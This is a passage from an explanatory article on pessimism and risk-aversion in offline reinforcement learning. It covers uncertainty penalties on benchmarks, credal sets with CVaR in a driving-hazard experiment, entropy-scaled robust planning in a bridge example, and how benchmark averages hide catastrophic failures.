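| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
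| AntMaze (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On the D4RL locomotion tasks, a mild penalty barely lowers the score, while the heaviest lowers it by more than a quarter. In AntMaze, even the mildest penalty ruins performance, but the best competing method is also pessimistic, with a different design, so the form of pessimism matters as well as the amount. The comparison also favours using no penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings without one.

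The penalty greatly improved scores on some datasets. It raised the score on one hopping dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, and on another from 24.5 to 48.2. Each needed a different penalty, and the results don't show how to pick the right one in advance.

Other recent work is also divided on pessimism. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids uncertainty penalties on the grounds that they may stop an agent from fully using what its world-models have learned. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) keeps an adjustable amount of pessimism and proves that its value estimates never fall as designers reduce it.

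### When the record contains no crash

An agent that learns from a record can mistake the absence of accidents for safety. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, test this with a simulated car on a grid. A short route to the target crosses three hazard cells, and the car crashes in about 27 per cent of drives along it. A longer detour is safe, but the short route earns more on average despite the crashes. The record covers the rest of the map well, but includes only k observations of each hazard cell.

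If the three cells are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about 10 per cent of the time. With five observations of each cell, about one record in five contains no crash. For those records, the best single estimate of the danger is zero.

Löhr and colleagues instead keep a *credal set*, a set of all the probabilities that the evidence leaves plausible. A crash probability p belongs to the set if it explains the observations at least α times as well as the best estimate does. After k observations without a crash, this means

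(1 − p)^k ≥ α

With α set to 0.05 for illustration, the highest plausible probabilities are:

| Crash-free observations per cell | Best estimate | Highest plausible, one cell | Highest plausible, whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 45% | 83% |
| 20 | 0% | 14% | 36% |
| 100 | 0% | 3% | 9% |
| 200 | 0% | 1.5% | 4% |

The credal set deals with ignorance about the probability of a crash, but an agent also needs a reason to refuse a risk it knows about. For this, Löhr and colleagues use *conditional value-at-risk*, the average result over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent. If 27 per cent of drives on the short route end in a crash, the worst 5 per cent are all crashes, so the route scores as if every drive crashed.

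One agent maximised average reward using the best estimates, and it always took the short route. A second agent also used the best estimates but judged each route by its worst outcomes, and it took the short route as long as the record contained no crash. A third agent also judged each route by its worst outcomes but used the credal set instead of the best estimates, and it never crashed, whatever the number of observations.

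The last two agents use the same rule, so the difference between them must come from the credal set. But the experiment does not show whether the credal agent would ever use a short route that was safe. With the illustrative settings, after 200 clean observations of each cell, crashes could still make up nearly nine-tenths of the worst 5 per cent of drives. The agent might stay on the detour for hundreds more observations.

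The agent also knows from the start that a crash can happen in a hazard cell and how bad it would be, but not how likely it is. Since its designers listed the danger in advance, the experiment tests caution about a known danger whose probability is unknown, rather than about an unknown unknown.

For neural networks, Löhr and colleagues widen the set more when the training data contain fewer similar examples. They tested the resulting measure of uncertainty on photographs. When the familiar and unfamiliar collections were similar, it ranked an unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a familiar one 93 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 92 per cent for the best earlier method. A planner that searches for attractive errors may find the cases that the measure still misses.

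### Letting caution shrink as doubt falls

A penalty fixed in advance can be too weak at first and too strong once an agent has learned how its environment works. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, propose an agent called RATTL, whose caution depends on how unsure it still is. It has a finite list of possible environments and a probability b for each. Its overall doubt is the *entropy* of these probabilities:

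H = −(sum over the environments of b × ln b)

With two environments, H is 0.69 when they are equally likely, 0.06 when one has a probability of 99 per cent, and zero when the agent is certain. The agent averages its predictions over the environments, then plans for the worst prediction within a distance c × H of that average, where the designers choose c.

The distance is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. Ganguly and Křetínský chose it because the Kullback–Leibler divergence would exclude any outcome that has zero probability in the average prediction. In their example, a fall off a cliff has a predicted probability of zero, and the plan has an expected value of 57.5. With the same limit of 0.25, the worst case is −3.4 under the Kullback–Leibler divergence and −345 under the Wasserstein distance, which allows the fall a probability of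 40 per cent. This gives some protection against an outcome that no listed environment predicts, but the designers must still include the fall among the possible states and specify its distance from the others.

Their worked example is a bridge. Crawling across costs 20 and always succeeds. Sprinting costs 1 and succeeds in benign conditions, but in hostile ones the agent falls. Reaching the other side is worth 100 and falling −1,000. With c set to 1, the values are:

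| Probability that conditions are benign | Sprinting | Crawling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1,001 | −682 |
| 85% | −531 | −385 |
| 99% | 26 | 18 |

The agent crawls until it is about 98.3 per cent sure that conditions are benign, and then sprints. Ganguly and Křetínský note that this threshold does not depend on c here, because both actions get the same penalty. An agent with no added caution would therefore behave identically. Its average value for sprinting is 1,100 times the probability of benign conditions, minus 1,001, which exceeds the 80 it gets for crawling once that probability passes the same threshold.

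The example also shows that when an agent uses one measure of doubt for every action, doubt about something irrelevant to an action can make that action look dangerous. Crawling is worth 80 in both environments, yet the agent values it at −682 when it is most unsure.

The agent's doubt also doesn't shrink while it crawls, because crawling has the same result in both conditions. To find out which condition it is in, it would have to sprint or learn from some other source. Ganguly and Křetínský prove that the agent's value approaches the best possible one, but they assume that the agent keeps meeting situations that distinguish the environments. If only a dangerous action can distinguish them, the agent must again learn by trial. They also assume that the true environment is on the list. If it is not, the entropy of the agent's beliefs can fall to zero while those beliefs are wrong, and its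 caution disappears.

The paper also proves that the agent's value always lies between the value of a version whose caution never shrinks and the average value of knowing the environment. It acknowledges that this result concerns value and does not guarantee how the agent will behave. The paper does not test the agent at scale.

### What benchmark scores can show about catastrophe

Most offline benchmarks count a failure only as lost reward. When a simulated walking robot falls, the run ends, it earns nothing more, and the next run starts with the robot upright. A policy that falls at the first step in 5 per cent of runs and scores 100 in the rest averages 95, which beats a slower policy that always scores 90. The slower policy may be much better for a real robot on a staircase.

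Averages can also hide unreliable training. On one walking dataset, NEUBAY had the highest mean score, 106.4, but a standard deviation of 23 across six training runs. The method it overtook, which uses pessimistic value estimates, averaged 95.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Ni and colleagues tested each trained policy 20 times, or 120 times per dataset. Even if none of those 120 tests had ended in a fall, the true fall rate could be as high as 2.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

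The agents in these tests also get help they would not have with an unforeseen danger. Ni and colleagues assume that the agent knows the rule for when a run ends, so it does not have to discover that falling is a failure. Like most researchers in the field, they chose two settings for each dataset by trying candidates in the true environment. Designers cannot tune an agent this way where one bad trial could be a catastrophe.

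In the lever example, whether exploring is sensible depends on whether a mistake can be repaired. Suppose the unknown lever is equally likely to pay on 10 or 90 per cent of presses. Trying it ten times then gains 18 on average. If the first press might also end the run for good, the agent risks losing the 50 it could have earned from the known lever. An agent that maximises average reward still presses as long as the chance of that is below about 26 per cent. This is sensible if the run is a game that can restart, but not if ending it means destroying the robot's house or harming the people in it.

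Ni and colleagues themselves advise designers to bring back uncertainty penalties where safety is critical. In their tests, such a penalty lowers ordinary performance by anywhere from almost nothing to most of the score. The tests don't measure how large the penalty must be to prevent a disaster that appears in neither the record nor the benchmark.
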